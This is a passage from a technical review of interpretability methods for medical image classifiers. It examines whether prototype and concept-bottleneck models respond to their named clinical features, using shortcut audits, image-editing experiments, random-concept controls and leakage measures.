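Generated images give some support to the names of the three captured attributes. Raising the "sex" prototype's score made the rib cage smaller, and raising the "pacemaker" score made a pacemaker more visible. The "age" prototype responded most strongly around the upper spine, which Weng and colleagues tentatively link to hardening of the cartilage of the first rib. They acknowledge their limited medical expertise and say they don't intend to draw definitive clinical conclusions.

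### What belongs on the list of descriptors

If Weng and colleagues had tested only disease labels, they would have found no match for any prototype and no evidence of what the prototypes represented. A list of disease features can't reveal a shortcut because the matching procedure can return only names on the list.

It may even turn the shortcut into an apparent match. Suppose a prototype in the hypothetical mammogram classifier responds to a small metal marker that one hospital tapes to the skin over suspicious lumps. These are invented similarities between its patches and several phrases:

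| Phrase | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Calcification | 0.318 |
| High density | 0.301 |
| Spiculated margin | 0.293 |
| Metal marker on the skin | 0.352 |
| Empty phrase | 0.290 |

If the list contains only the three disease features, the prototype is named "calcification", perhaps because calcifications and the marker are both small and bright. The prototype's similarity to "calcification" is 0.028 higher than its similarity to the empty phrase, so the name would pass the 0.025 threshold used in the earlier example. A stricter threshold would avoid the wrong name but leave the prototype unnamed. Adding "metal marker on the skin" to the list reveals that the prototype matches the marker.

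The list should therefore include artefacts and patient characteristics as well as signs of disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists shortcuts that earlier studies found in medical images, including the hospital, the scanner's manufacturer and surgical skin markings. It also cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. A clinician looking at patches couldn't name a prototype that tracked such a characteristic. Researchers have to take the characteristic from patients' records and test whether the prototype score predicts it, as Weng and colleagues did.

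That test can give false alarms. Suppose a prototype scores high for every cancer and low for every benign case, regardless of the hospital. If 80% of hospital A's cases are cancers and 20% of hospital B's are, the AUROC for predicting that an image came from hospital A is

$$0.8\times0.8+\tfrac12(0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8)=0.80$$

where the second term counts ties as half. The prototype would "capture" the hospital by the 0.75 criterion without responding to anything about it. Repeating the calculation among cancers alone would give 0.5 and expose the mistake.

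Rane and colleagues observed this problem in skin cancer classifiers. They inserted a picture of a microscope lens into many of the melanoma images used for an audit. A common method, which checks whether a concept can be predicted from a network's internal values, assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance, even though no training image contained one. Their own method, which accounts for the diagnosis and the other concepts together, assigned it less than 1%.

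Even a long list of concepts will be incomplete. Rane and colleagues' method also measures how much of a network's output the listed concepts fail to explain. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and the person's true age left about 22% of the output unexplained. This could mean a concept is missing, or that the network uses a listed concept in a way the linear method can't detect.

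### Fractures, casts and coloured patches

The most detailed audit of medical prototypes is *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023). They trained PIP-Net on images of skin lesions and three sets of bone X-rays. A trauma surgeon then helped them compare the ankle and hip prototypes with medical literature and classification standards.

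Several ankle prototypes agreed well with medical knowledge. One consistently located fractures of the fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg. It responded most strongly to Weber B fractures, the most common type in a standard classification, although the training images were labeled only "fracture" or "no fracture". Another responded at the inner ankle bone, where fractures are common.

A few prototypes with low weights responded to soft tissue at the top of the foot or ankle, with no apparent medical relevance. Nauta and colleagues suggest checking whether such prototypes contain discriminative features not yet known in medicine. A more ordinary possible explanation is that they detect swelling, which a list of bone fractures would leave out.

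Another ankle prototype responded to casts and splints, and the classifier used it as evidence of a fracture. The X-rays with casts and splints came from follow-up visits and should not have been in the dataset. Metal plates and screws were similarly prominent in MURA, a public collection of bone X-rays, but they were legitimate evidence because MURA's label "abnormal" includes surgical hardware. Whether an unmatched prototype is a shortcut therefore depends partly on what the label means.

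The hip classifier was 94.0% accurate, but 20 of its 42 prototypes for fracture responded only to one type of X-ray view. The hospital takes this view in the emergency room when a patient can't move, and the edge of the bed is sometimes visible. Immobility is a good reason to suspect a broken hip, but the doctor already knows the patient can't move, and the type of view doesn't show whether the bone is broken. When the researchers switched off these prototypes, the classifier gave zero scores to about half of the images with that view, because it had found no other evidence in them.

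In the skin dataset, half of the benign images contained coloured calibration patches, and none of the malignant images did. Nauta and colleagues identified 43 prototypes that often overlapped with these patches and set their weights to zero, without retraining. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, including malignant images with a patch pasted in.

| Test images | Original | Patch prototypes off |
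|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patches | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign, without patches | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Malignant | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, with a pasted patch | 9.1 | 65.7 |

The original classifier relied so heavily on the patches that a pasted one usually overrode the signs of cancer. Switching off the prototypes removed nearly all of this effect. The gap that remained, between 69.3% and 65.7%, is about 13 images and may exist because some of the other prototypes still respond weakly to patches. This worked far better than when Dreyer and colleagues removed artefact neurons from a melanoma classifier, which remained sensitive to redness. The researchers here had the advantage of masks that showed exactly where the patches were, so they didn't have to rely on names.

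### Irrelevant prototypes in breast tissue

Shortcuts may be more likely when a classifier separates only two classes, as many medical classifiers do. Choukali, Amirani and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification*, trained ProtoPNet to tell benign from malignant tissue. In one experiment, the model was about 85% accurate, although pathologists judged its malignant prototypes irrelevant.

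The researchers suspected that a simple background difference is often enough for a classifier to tell two classes apart. They trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 2, 10 and 50 bird species, and the prototypes they examined moved from the background to the bird as the number of species grew. Adding species also added training images, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

To remedy this, they divided each diagnosis into $K$ clusters of similar images and trained ProtoPNet to recognise the clusters, called pseudo-classes. They then mapped each predicted cluster back to "benign" or "malignant". A background feature that separates the two diagnoses may not separate the clusters within them. But it could if the clusters reflected an artefact such as staining, which is possible because they came from the features of an ordinary network trained on the same images.

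Three pathologists rated each prototype's medical relevance from 0 to 3, without knowing which model it came from. The table gives the average rating as a percentage of the maximum, with standard deviations across five divisions of the data.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Relevance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 80.9 ± 7.3 | 59.3 ± 20.2 |
| 2 clusters per diagnosis | 88.3 ± 4.6 | 73.5 ± 7.2 |
| 4 clusters per diagnosis | 86.6 ± 5.5 | 67.9 ± 14.3 |
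| 8 clusters per diagnosis | 84.2 ± 4.2 | 77.6 ± 12.6 |

Pseudo-classes improved both measures, although the most accurate version didn't have the most relevant prototypes. When Choukali and colleagues trained the same ProtoPNet three times, its malignant prototypes scored 4%, 63% and 71% for relevance. We may therefore learn little about one trained network by auditing another, even if their design and data are identical.

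### Recent audits and what removal can show

More recent audits also found artefacts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses "prototype" for a typical pattern of important neurons in an ordinary classifier. In a melanoma classifier, one prototype focused on a microscope artefact that researchers had deliberately inserted, and in a chest X-ray classifier, one focused on a brightness artefact. In a third dataset, no prototype focused mainly on the known artefact, so an audit that finds no artefact prototype doesn't rule out a shortcut. *DDxBasis* (2026) also used a planted shortcut, a green dot, and found that its method gathered the dot's scattered influence into one named direction that researchers could remove. Planting a known artefact is a useful check on any audit, though real shortcuts may be harder to find.

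Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract 74 concepts from tissue slides. A pathologist viewed the ten strongest patches for each concept. Five concepts were artefacts. In a prostate cancer classifier, three of the ten most influential concepts had no diagnostic content and reflected blurred areas or tissue borders. After the researchers set the unwanted concepts to zero and retrained the classifier, its accuracy was still 91.6%, so those concepts were evidently not needed for that accuracy. The test slides came from the same collection, however, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier had become more reliable on slides from other collections.

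Removing a prototype can also reduce accuracy sharply without showing what the prototype responds to. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025), people without medical expertise reviewed a skin lesion classifier with 21 prototypes. Ten appeared to respond to areas outside the lesion or to duplicate another prototype. The paper's method searches for new final-layer weights that preserve performance without the unwanted prototypes. It removed nine of the ten, and accuracy went from 70.4% to 71.0%.

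The method predicted that removing the tenth prototype would cause a substantial loss, and when Donnelly and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The classifier relied on that prototype, but the prototype could have been responding to a shortcut in the surrounding skin, a real sign beyond the lesion's edge, or the lesion itself. The lesion is a possibility because the numbers in a feature-map cell can carry information from outside the displayed patch.

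## Experiments that change the image to see what a prototype responds to

Researchers change part of an image and recompute the prototype score to find out what the prototype responds to. But much of the appeal of prototype classifiers comes from an argument that, if correct, would make such experiments unnecessary.

### The argument that prototype explanations are faithful by construction

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

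1. The network computes its prototype scores on the way to its output.
2. It computes each class score from those prototype scores and nothing else.
3. Therefore, an explanation that lists the prototypes and their scores gives the reason for the diagnosis.

A heatmap calculated afterwards for an ordinary network only approximates what the network did. ProtoPNet and PIP-Net calculate their class scores from how strongly the image matches each prototype, so an explanation that gives those numbers is accurate, such as "cell 23 is at a squared distance of 0.05 from prototype 7, which adds 3.04 points to malignant". But a doctor sees two patches, or reads the words "spiculated margin", and this way of calculating scores doesn't guarantee that the network's vectors for those patches are close because of what the doctor sees in them.

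Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a prototype explanation works only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. Even that may not be enough, because a radiologist who compares margins and a network that compares densities could agree on which masses are alike.

*Birds look like cars* gives an extreme example of the premises holding while the explanation fails. The researchers took bird classifiers and replaced every prototype with the closest vector from photographs of cars. The best classifier still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before. One explanation matched a bird's eye to a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. The class scores still came entirely from the prototype scores. Presumably the car vectors worked as reference points because birds of different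 species lie at different distances from them. Although the substitution was artificial, it shows that a network can classify well by comparing images with patches that have nothing to do with the task.

### Noise and compression

Hoffmann and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on bird photographs by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. They chose a prototype, such as a bird's head, and searched for noise $\delta$ that would move its best match from the correct cells $S$ to some other cells $T$, such as those on the stomach:

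$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{u\in T}s_u(x+\delta)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{u\in S}s_u(x+\delta),\qquad |\delta_i|\le\frac{8}{255}$$

Here $s_u$ is the prototype's similarity to cell $u$, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the published examples, the network still classified the species correctly but matched the head prototype to the stomach. The researchers then tried to move the match for any of the five highest-scoring prototypes in each of 200 photographs. They succeeded in 99.5% of photographs for one network and 93.0% for another. Training the networks on noisy images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

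The experiment shows that a high prototype score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance. It gives little evidence about what produces the scores of ordinary images, because a hospital scan won't contain noise that someone has optimised against the network.

Their second experiment is closer to something that could happen in a hospital. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces that people rarely notice. One network classified 80.2% of test images correctly when the photographs of those same species were compressed, and 44.8% when no test images were. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by roughly 70 percentage points. Prototype scores also dropped sharply, although the patches looked the same, so a user comparing the similar-looking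 birds would have had no hint that compression mattered.

Randomly compressing half of the training images largely solved this problem. Accuracy was at most two points lower than with ordinary training, although some unexplained changes in the scores remained.

In medicine, the equivalent of the compressed species would be a hospital that treats more cancers and also stores or acquires its images differently. Such differences affect classifiers. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. The AUC fell by 0.05 on average when researchers tested models on images from a different manufacturer's scanner or a different protocol. That figure measures diagnostic performance, but researchers could use the same images to test whether a prototype's score also changes with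 the scanner. If a prototype named "spiculated margin" scored much lower after recompression that left the spicules visible, the name would at best describe only part of what the prototype responds to.

### Pixels outside the displayed patch

The patch that a user sees may not contain everything that produced the score. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) warns that any smooth shading in ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity maps probably comes from the enlargement. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that the similarity in a single cell of the map may depend on the whole image.

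Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this dependence. They drew the usual box around a bird photograph's best match, left every pixel inside it unchanged, and searched for noise outside it that would lower the prototype score. If $\bar x$ is the altered image, the relative fall in the score is

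$$\frac{s_j(x)-s_j(\bar x)}{s_j(x)}$$

If the score depended only on the box, the fall would be zero. They then retrained each of four prototype designs to depend less on the surroundings by covering random parts of the images with grey or noise. For three of the designs, they also penalised the network if its similarities changed when they blacked out everything outside the matched region.

| Model | Average fall in score (%) | Fall after retraining (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
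|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 1.7 | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 8.4 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 1.7 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 0.1 | 81.6 | 82.6 |

In the worked mammogram example, a fall of 23.7% would reduce the "spiculated margin" score from 3.04 to 2.32 and the malignant probability from 95% to 86%, without changing the displayed patch. Retraining greatly reduced the effect for three of the four designs without reducing accuracy, so the dependence isn't inherent to prototype classifiers. Ordinary differences in the area around the patch may also affect the score less than noise designed to lower it.

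Even a fall of zero would not confirm the prototype's name, because a prototype that responded only to density inside the box could also produce that result.

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared ways of drawing the patch by deleting the pixels that each method marked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and measuring how far the similarity fell. Deleting the pixels marked by the standard patches of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree lowered the similarity less than deleting those marked by two methods that trace the score back through the network to individual pixels. In one example, the standard patch suggested that a ProtoTree was comparing tree branches, when it was also using the bird. Schlinge and colleagues used one of the tracing methods, Prototypical Relevance Propagation, for all the models they evaluated.

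Imprecise patches can therefore make a network look more biased than it is. Some of the mammography prototypes whose patches never covered the centre of a lesion may have been responding partly to a lesion just outside the patch. A clinician who rates these prototypes as irrelevant would be judging how the patches were drawn as well as the network.

### Concept scores that use the wrong region

Researchers have asked the same question about concept bottleneck models, in which each score has a name from the start. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) mapped the pixels that influenced each concept's score in bird photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. The researchers thought the mapping methods might be partly responsible.

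Their test on knee X-rays needed no maps. They trained models that could pass only one concept, such as a bone spur, to the part that predicts the arthritis grade. When they trained both parts together, the typical error in the grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. Models given the radiologists' rating of the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The lower errors from joint training are evidence of leakage, because a "bone spur" score can't predict the grade better than the true bone spur rating unless it contains other information about the grade. Training the two parts independently gave errors between 0.58 and 0.79, close to those from the radiologists' ratings.

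In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the region that a concept describes or the region of an unrelated concept, and measured the average change in the first concept's predicted probability.

| Images | Concept's own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
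| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On the bird photographs, it hardly mattered which region they masked. The model could still predict the colour of a hidden tail by inferring it from the head or body. The labels encourage this because, as Margeloiu and colleagues explain, every training image of a species has the same concept labels, so anything that identifies the species also predicts its tail colour.

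Newer bottleneck designs seemed more stable, but they were no more faithful on the bird images. In one of them, removing the region a concept describes, such as the tail for "tail colour", changed the concept's score by 0.008. Removing an unrelated region changed it by 0.007, so the score can't depend much on the region it is supposed to describe.

Raman and colleagues also searched for the most damaging change outside the concept's region, much as Sacha and colleagues did. On the simple shapes, such changes could completely reverse the predictions of the model that had responded mainly to the right region in the masking test. These searches reveal any sensitivity the network has, even one that nobody is likely to trigger, while masking measures the effect of removing one piece of evidence. The masking result is more relevant to deciding whether "spiculated margin" is a fair name for a prototype.

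The researchers also compared real images that shared a concept but differed in other ways. The concept's predicted probability varied less when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. For mammograms, it may therefore help to collect more unusual cases, such as round masses with spicules.

### Accurate probes that track another feature

A prototype whose score accurately predicts a radiologist's "spiculated" label may still be responding to something that accompanies spicules. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated the same problem in probes, simple linear classifiers trained to detect a named concept from a network's internal vectors.

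They first trained a probe to detect horses. They then collected horse-free images that the probe had misclassified as containing horses, often because of similar surroundings, and trained a second probe with those images labeled "horse". They repeated this for 148 concepts. The second probes were 74% accurate on average, although they had never received a real example of their concept, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for guessing. Much of the first probes' accuracy evidently came from features that accompany the concept.

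The researchers propose three classes of measure to use alongside accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test images with random new backgrounds, which removes the usual clues from the surroundings.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from inside its outline.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe responds to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image, removing colour, adding noise or replacing the background.

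The table compares an ordinary probe with one that learned from outlines of the objects.

| Measure | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.829 | 0.633 |
| Hard accuracy | 0.551 | 0.590 |
| Segmentation score | 0.161 | 0.231 |
| Robustness to new backgrounds | 0.938 | 0.990 |

The ordinary probe was far more accurate on normal images, but on new backgrounds it did little better than guessing. The robustness scores are harder to interpret. If $v$ is the probe's direction, with length 1, and $\Delta z$ is the change in the network's vector when the image changes, the score is the average of

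$$1-\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z|}{\lVert\Delta z\rVert}$$

In a 10,000-dimensional space, a random direction would score about 0.99 because it would be nearly perpendicular to almost any change. A probe can therefore be robust without detecting anything, so the measure is useful only alongside evidence that the probe responds to its concept.

All three measures could be adapted for prototypes, but replacing the background would only help distinguish a response to a mass from a response to its surroundings, not a response to the mass's margin from a response to its density. A version of hard accuracy for spicules would need masses without the features that usually accompany spicules.

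### Training and architectures that narrow the gap

PIP-Net's training, which rewards giving a patch the same prototype in two altered versions of an image, answers part of Hoffmann and colleagues' criticism. If $z'_u$ and $z''_u$ are the prototype probabilities for the same patch in the two versions, training reduces

$$L_A=-\sum_u\log(z'_u\cdot z''_u)$$

Suppose there are only two prototypes. If both versions give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.82 and the patch adds 0.20 to the loss. If the second version gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the product is 0.18 and the patch adds 1.71.

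The training helps only with the kinds of alteration that it includes. A network that never trains on differences in compression may remain sensitive to them. Some standard alterations are also questionable in medicine. Random changes in brightness are harmless for birds, but they could teach a mammogram classifier to ignore density, which is a clinical descriptor. (For a prototype meant to detect margins, that might be an advantage.)

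PIP-Net's training also does not ensure that all the patches with a given prototype share a feature that a person could name. PIP-Net has no stored prototype vectors to replace with car prototypes, but *Birds look like cars* still found ways to keep its explanations from showing what had changed a prediction.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, responded by redesigning the network so that its explanations add up exactly. FaCT contains a sparse autoencoder, and the rest of the network receives only what the autoencoder reconstructs from its concepts. The other layers are of a type called B-cos, which lets researchers write any value inside the network as a weighted sum of its inputs. For concept $k$ and class $c$,

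$$\text{activation}_k=\sum_i \text{contribution of pixel } i,\qquad \ell_c=\sum_k\text{contribution of concept } k$$

Nothing is lost between the pixels and the concept, or between the concept and the class score. This removes the problem of imprecise patches, and it lowered accuracy by less than 3% on a large set of everyday photographs.

Even so, an exact sum doesn't show what would happen if a pixel changed, because the weights applied to the pixels also depend on the image. For example, a B-cos unit with two inputs and learned weights $w=(0.71,\,0.71)$ has the output $(w\cdot x)\,|\cos(w,x)|$. For the input $(1,\,1)$, the output is 1.41, and each input contributes 0.71. Setting one input to zero reduces the output by 0.91, to 0.50. Measuring the effect of removing spicules therefore still requires removing them from the image.

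Naming the concepts remains a separate problem. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that FaCT's concepts need not match any part that people have annotated. When they used a CLIP-based method to name some of the concepts in a basketball photograph, it produced "balls" and "jerseys", but it gave the name "flexible" to a concept that seemed to respond to limbs.

### Editing a mammogram

In a medical version of these experiments, a researcher could test the hypothetical "spiculated margin" prototype on spiculated masses that the network hadn't trained on. An expert would mark three zones in each image: the interior of the mass, its margin and the surrounding tissue. The margin zone has to include the full length of the spicules, which extend into the tissue around the mass. Otherwise, replacing the surrounding tissue would also remove parts of the spicules, and a prototype that responded to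 spicules would seem to respond to the tissue.

The researcher would then edit one zone at a time and recompute the prototype score. The table gives invented average drops in score for two prototypes, both of which originally scored 3.04.

| Edit | Prototype A | Prototype B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin redrawn with different spicules | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Margin redrawn without spicules | 2.20 | 0.35 |
| Surrounding tissue replaced | 0.25 | 1.60 |
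| Density of the interior lowered | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The first row is a control for the editing itself. It uses the same tool on the same pixels but keeps the spicules, so losing them cannot explain any fall. After subtracting that fall, removing the spicules has an effect of 2.05 for prototype A and 0.20 for prototype B. Prototype A's name is therefore accurate, but prototype B responds mainly to the tissue around the mass, even though its top ten patches might all show spiculated margins. The edits to the tissue and the interior would need their own controls, such as replacing the tissue with very similar tissue.

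Because the prototype score is a maximum over cells, the researcher has to edit the whole margin. Suppose one stretch of spicules scores 3.04 and another scores 2.95. Erasing only the first would lower the prototype score by just 0.09, so the prototype would appear not to respond to spicules. Recording which cell gives the maximum after each edit also helps, since the best match may have moved to another part of the breast.

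Adding spicules to smooth masses would be a useful further test. Removing a feature might lower the score merely because the edited patch looks unlike anything in the training data, but this would not as easily explain a higher score after adding spicules.

### Keeping the edits realistic

A black mask is easy to apply, but no real mammogram contains one, and the network may react to its sharp edges. Raman and colleagues checked for this by repeating their test with an average colour instead of black, and confirmed their results. Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted no more than 2% of each image for a similar reason. Blurring looks more natural but may replace one suspicious descriptor with another. A spiculated margin becomes indistinct when blurred, so the experiment would compare two suspicious margins instead of a spiculated margin and a smooth one.

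An image-generating model could redraw the margin convincingly, but it might change other features too. If most smooth masses in its training data have low density, removing the spicules may also make the mass less dense. A fall in the prototype score could then come from either change. The researcher should measure the brightness, size and shape of the mass before and after, and discard edits that alter them too much.

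Radiologists can provide another check by trying to sort a mixture of real and edited images. If they are right about half the time, the edits leave no traces that they can see. They should also describe each mass, to confirm that the edit changed its margin but not its density. The JPEG experiment shows that a network can respond strongly to traces that people miss, so the control edits are necessary even if every image looks real.

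Researchers can avoid unrealistic edits by comparing prototype scores for unedited images of irregular masses with and without spicules, as described earlier, although those masses will also differ in other ways. Editing images and comparing unedited ones have different weaknesses, so it would be reassuring if the results agreed. If removing spicules lowered a score by 2.05 but the scores of real masses with and without spicules differed by only 0.30, researchers would have reason to suspect the edits.

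## Testing whether the diagnosis depends on the named feature

To claim that a network classified a mass as malignant because of its spiculated margin, a researcher needs evidence that spicules in the image affect the prototype score and that the score affects the diagnosis. Editing the image and recomputing the score tests only whether spicules affect the score.

The link from score to diagnosis is much easier to test because no image has to change. The researcher overwrites the prototype's score and recomputes the diagnosis, which is called a concept intervention. But this changes the score without changing the clinical feature, so the diagnosis changes by the same amount whatever the prototype responds to. Most of the evidence on such interventions comes from concept bottleneck models.

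### Setting concept scores to zero

*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes HyperCBM, a model trained to grade placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous condition in which the placenta attaches too deeply to the womb. The dataset has 671 ultrasound scans with three levels of severity and 45 concepts. A vision-language model proposed the concepts, and two senior obstetric radiologists confirmed them. HyperCBM uses a hypergraph, a structure that links groups of related concepts so that information can pass between them.

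To test whether the grading depends on the concepts, Yang and colleagues set every concept score above a threshold to zero.

| Scores set to zero | AUC for severity (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.67 | 72.89 |
| Those above 0.8 | 84.14 | 71.26 |
| Those above 0.1 | 70.21 | 56.44 |

They conclude that the classifier relies strongly on the predicted concepts. A strict bottleneck guarantees some dependence on the concept scores, because the final classifier receives nothing else. Setting all the scores to zero gives every scan the same input and therefore the same output, so the AUC must fall to 50% whatever the concepts are called. The drop from 86.67% to 70.21% shows that the scores matter, but it doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly.

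HyperCBM isn't a strict bottleneck, which makes the remaining 70% hard to interpret. For each concept it computes two vectors from the image, $c^+$ for "present" and $c^-$ for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept score $p$:

$$c=p\,c^+ +(1-p)\,c^-$$

The hypergraph combines these mixtures before the final classifier uses them. If $p$ is zero, $c^-$ remains and can still contain information about the scan. Some of the remaining performance may also come from concepts that scored below 0.1 and kept their scores.

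There is also some reason to doubt the concept names. On the placenta scans, HyperCBM's average AUC for recognising the concepts never exceeded 72%, however many concept labels it was trained on, while its AUC for severity reached 93%. The gap could be legitimate, since 45 weak indicators can combine into a strong one. It could also mean that the model grades severity partly from information that the concepts don't describe.

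Zeroing many scores at once also creates combinations that never occurred in training, such as a severe case with no abnormal signs. These unfamiliar inputs may cause part of the drop. Replacing each score with another patient's score would break its link to the scan while keeping its value realistic.

Yang and colleagues report no baseline that uses meaningless concepts. To run this random-concept control, a researcher would replace the 45 concept scores with 45 random combinations of the network's features, train a new final classifier on them, and zero as many scores per scan as before. If the control model's AUC fell from 85% to 69%, the drop in the original model would be no evidence that the names are accurate. If the control model's AUC were only 62% before any scores were zeroed, the named scores would evidently contain diagnostic information that arbitrary combinations lack, although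 the names still might not describe that information.

A different control, zeroing randomly chosen concepts in the original model, can show that the "placental lacunae" score affects the grading more than most other scores do, but not whether that score responds to lacunae (blood-filled spaces in the placenta).

### Accurate classification from meaningless scores

It may seem unlikely that random combinations could support a diagnosis nearly as well as clinical concepts. A small example shows how they can. Suppose a network describes an image with two features, $f_1=1$ and $f_2=2$, and computes a malignant score of $2f_1+f_2=4$. A researcher inserts a bottleneck with two arbitrary scores, the sum and the difference of the features:

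$$s_1=f_1+f_2=3,\qquad s_2=f_1-f_2=-1$$

The original features can be recovered exactly:

$$f_1=\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}=1,\qquad f_2=\frac{s_1-s_2}{2}=2$$

The final classifier can do this without a separate step by using the weights 1.5 and 0.5, which give $1.5s_1+0.5s_2=4.5-0.5=4$, the same malignant score as before.

If the researcher calls $s_1$ "spiculated margin" and $s_2$ "irregular shape", the explanation will be that the spiculated margin added 4.5 points to the malignant score and the irregular shape subtracted 0.5. A concept intervention would seem to confirm this explanation, since setting $s_1$ to zero lowers the score from 4 to −0.5.

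Schmalwasser and colleagues give a general version of this construction. Suppose that a network has $d$ features but that they vary along only $m$ independent directions, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. A random matrix $P$ turns the feature vector $f$ into $K$ meaningless scores, $s=Pf$. If $K$ is at least $m$, then with probability 1

$$f=U(PU)^{+}s$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. For example, if 512 features varied along only 30 directions, 30 random scores would be enough to recover all of them. Real features probably lie on a curved surface, not a flat one. In that case the number of random scores needed to preserve the distances between images grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, but only with the logarithm of the number of features. Recovering features from a curved surface may also take a more flexible classifier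 than a linear one.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random scores on bird photographs, two collections of photographs of everyday things, and artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes. As they added random scores, a linear classifier's accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random scores.

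They also found a way to expose the problem when the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts is known. In the artificial images, an object's shape, colour and texture determine its class, so the researchers could replace the learned final classifier with the correct rule. That rule works only if each score has the meaning its name implies.

| How the model learned its concepts | Accuracy with learned classifier | Accuracy with correct rule |
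|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP's labels | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3's labels | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO's labels | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Random guessing would score about 0.03. The learned classifiers had adapted to scores that didn't measure what they were supposed to, whether because the training images looked different or because the labelling models made systematic errors.

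Medicine rarely has an exact rule for turning named features into a diagnosis, but dermatologists have the seven-point checklist. A researcher could apply the checklist to a model's concept scores in place of the learned classifier, and then to dermatologists' labels for the same lesions. If the checklist gave much more accurate diagnoses with the dermatologists' labels, the model's scores would probably not measure the features they are named after.

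De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested meaningless concept names rather than meaningless scores. They replaced every concept in bottleneck models for identifying birds with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". An image-text model then labelled the training images for these phrases as though they were real concepts.

One existing method, VLG-CBM, was almost as accurate with random phrases as a network without a bottleneck, which identified 76.67% of birds correctly. VLG-CBM needed only one or two phrases per prediction. This happened because it assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in images of those species. A model that learns to detect "bird pizza" from such labels is in effect learning to detect the species. When De Santis and colleagues had the phrases labelled in all the images, accuracy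 dropped substantially for both random and real concepts. Real concepts then did slightly better than random ones, but only when few concepts contributed to each prediction.

De Santis and colleagues' own method finds concepts with a sparse autoencoder and has a language model name them. With three to five concepts per prediction, models using these names were clearly more accurate than models using random words, but with ten or more, the advantage disappeared. Limiting the number of concepts reduces the problem, but even with few concepts, the random-word models did much better than chance.

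These experiments with random scores and random words all used non-medical images. The algebra holds for any network, but the results don't show how many random scores a mammogram classifier would need. The labelling mistake could easily occur in medicine. If a language model lists descriptors of melanoma and an image-text model searches for them only in images of melanomas, any phrase on the list will in effect become a label for melanoma.

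### Leakage and how to measure it

Concept accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, which is information about the diagnosis that a concept score carries beyond whether the named feature is present. Suppose a model gives spiculated cancers a "spiculated margin" score of 0.95 and spiculated benign masses a score of 0.60. Both scores count as "present", so concept accuracy is perfect, but the final classifier can use the difference to tell the cancers from the benign masses. Schmalwasser and colleagues found signs of leakage even in a model that predicted every concept correctly.

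One way to measure leakage is to train a classifier on the model's concept scores $\hat c$ and another on experts' labels $c$ for the same concepts, then compare their accuracy on new images:

$$\text{leakage}=\text{accuracy}(\hat c\to y)-\text{accuracy}(c\to y)$$

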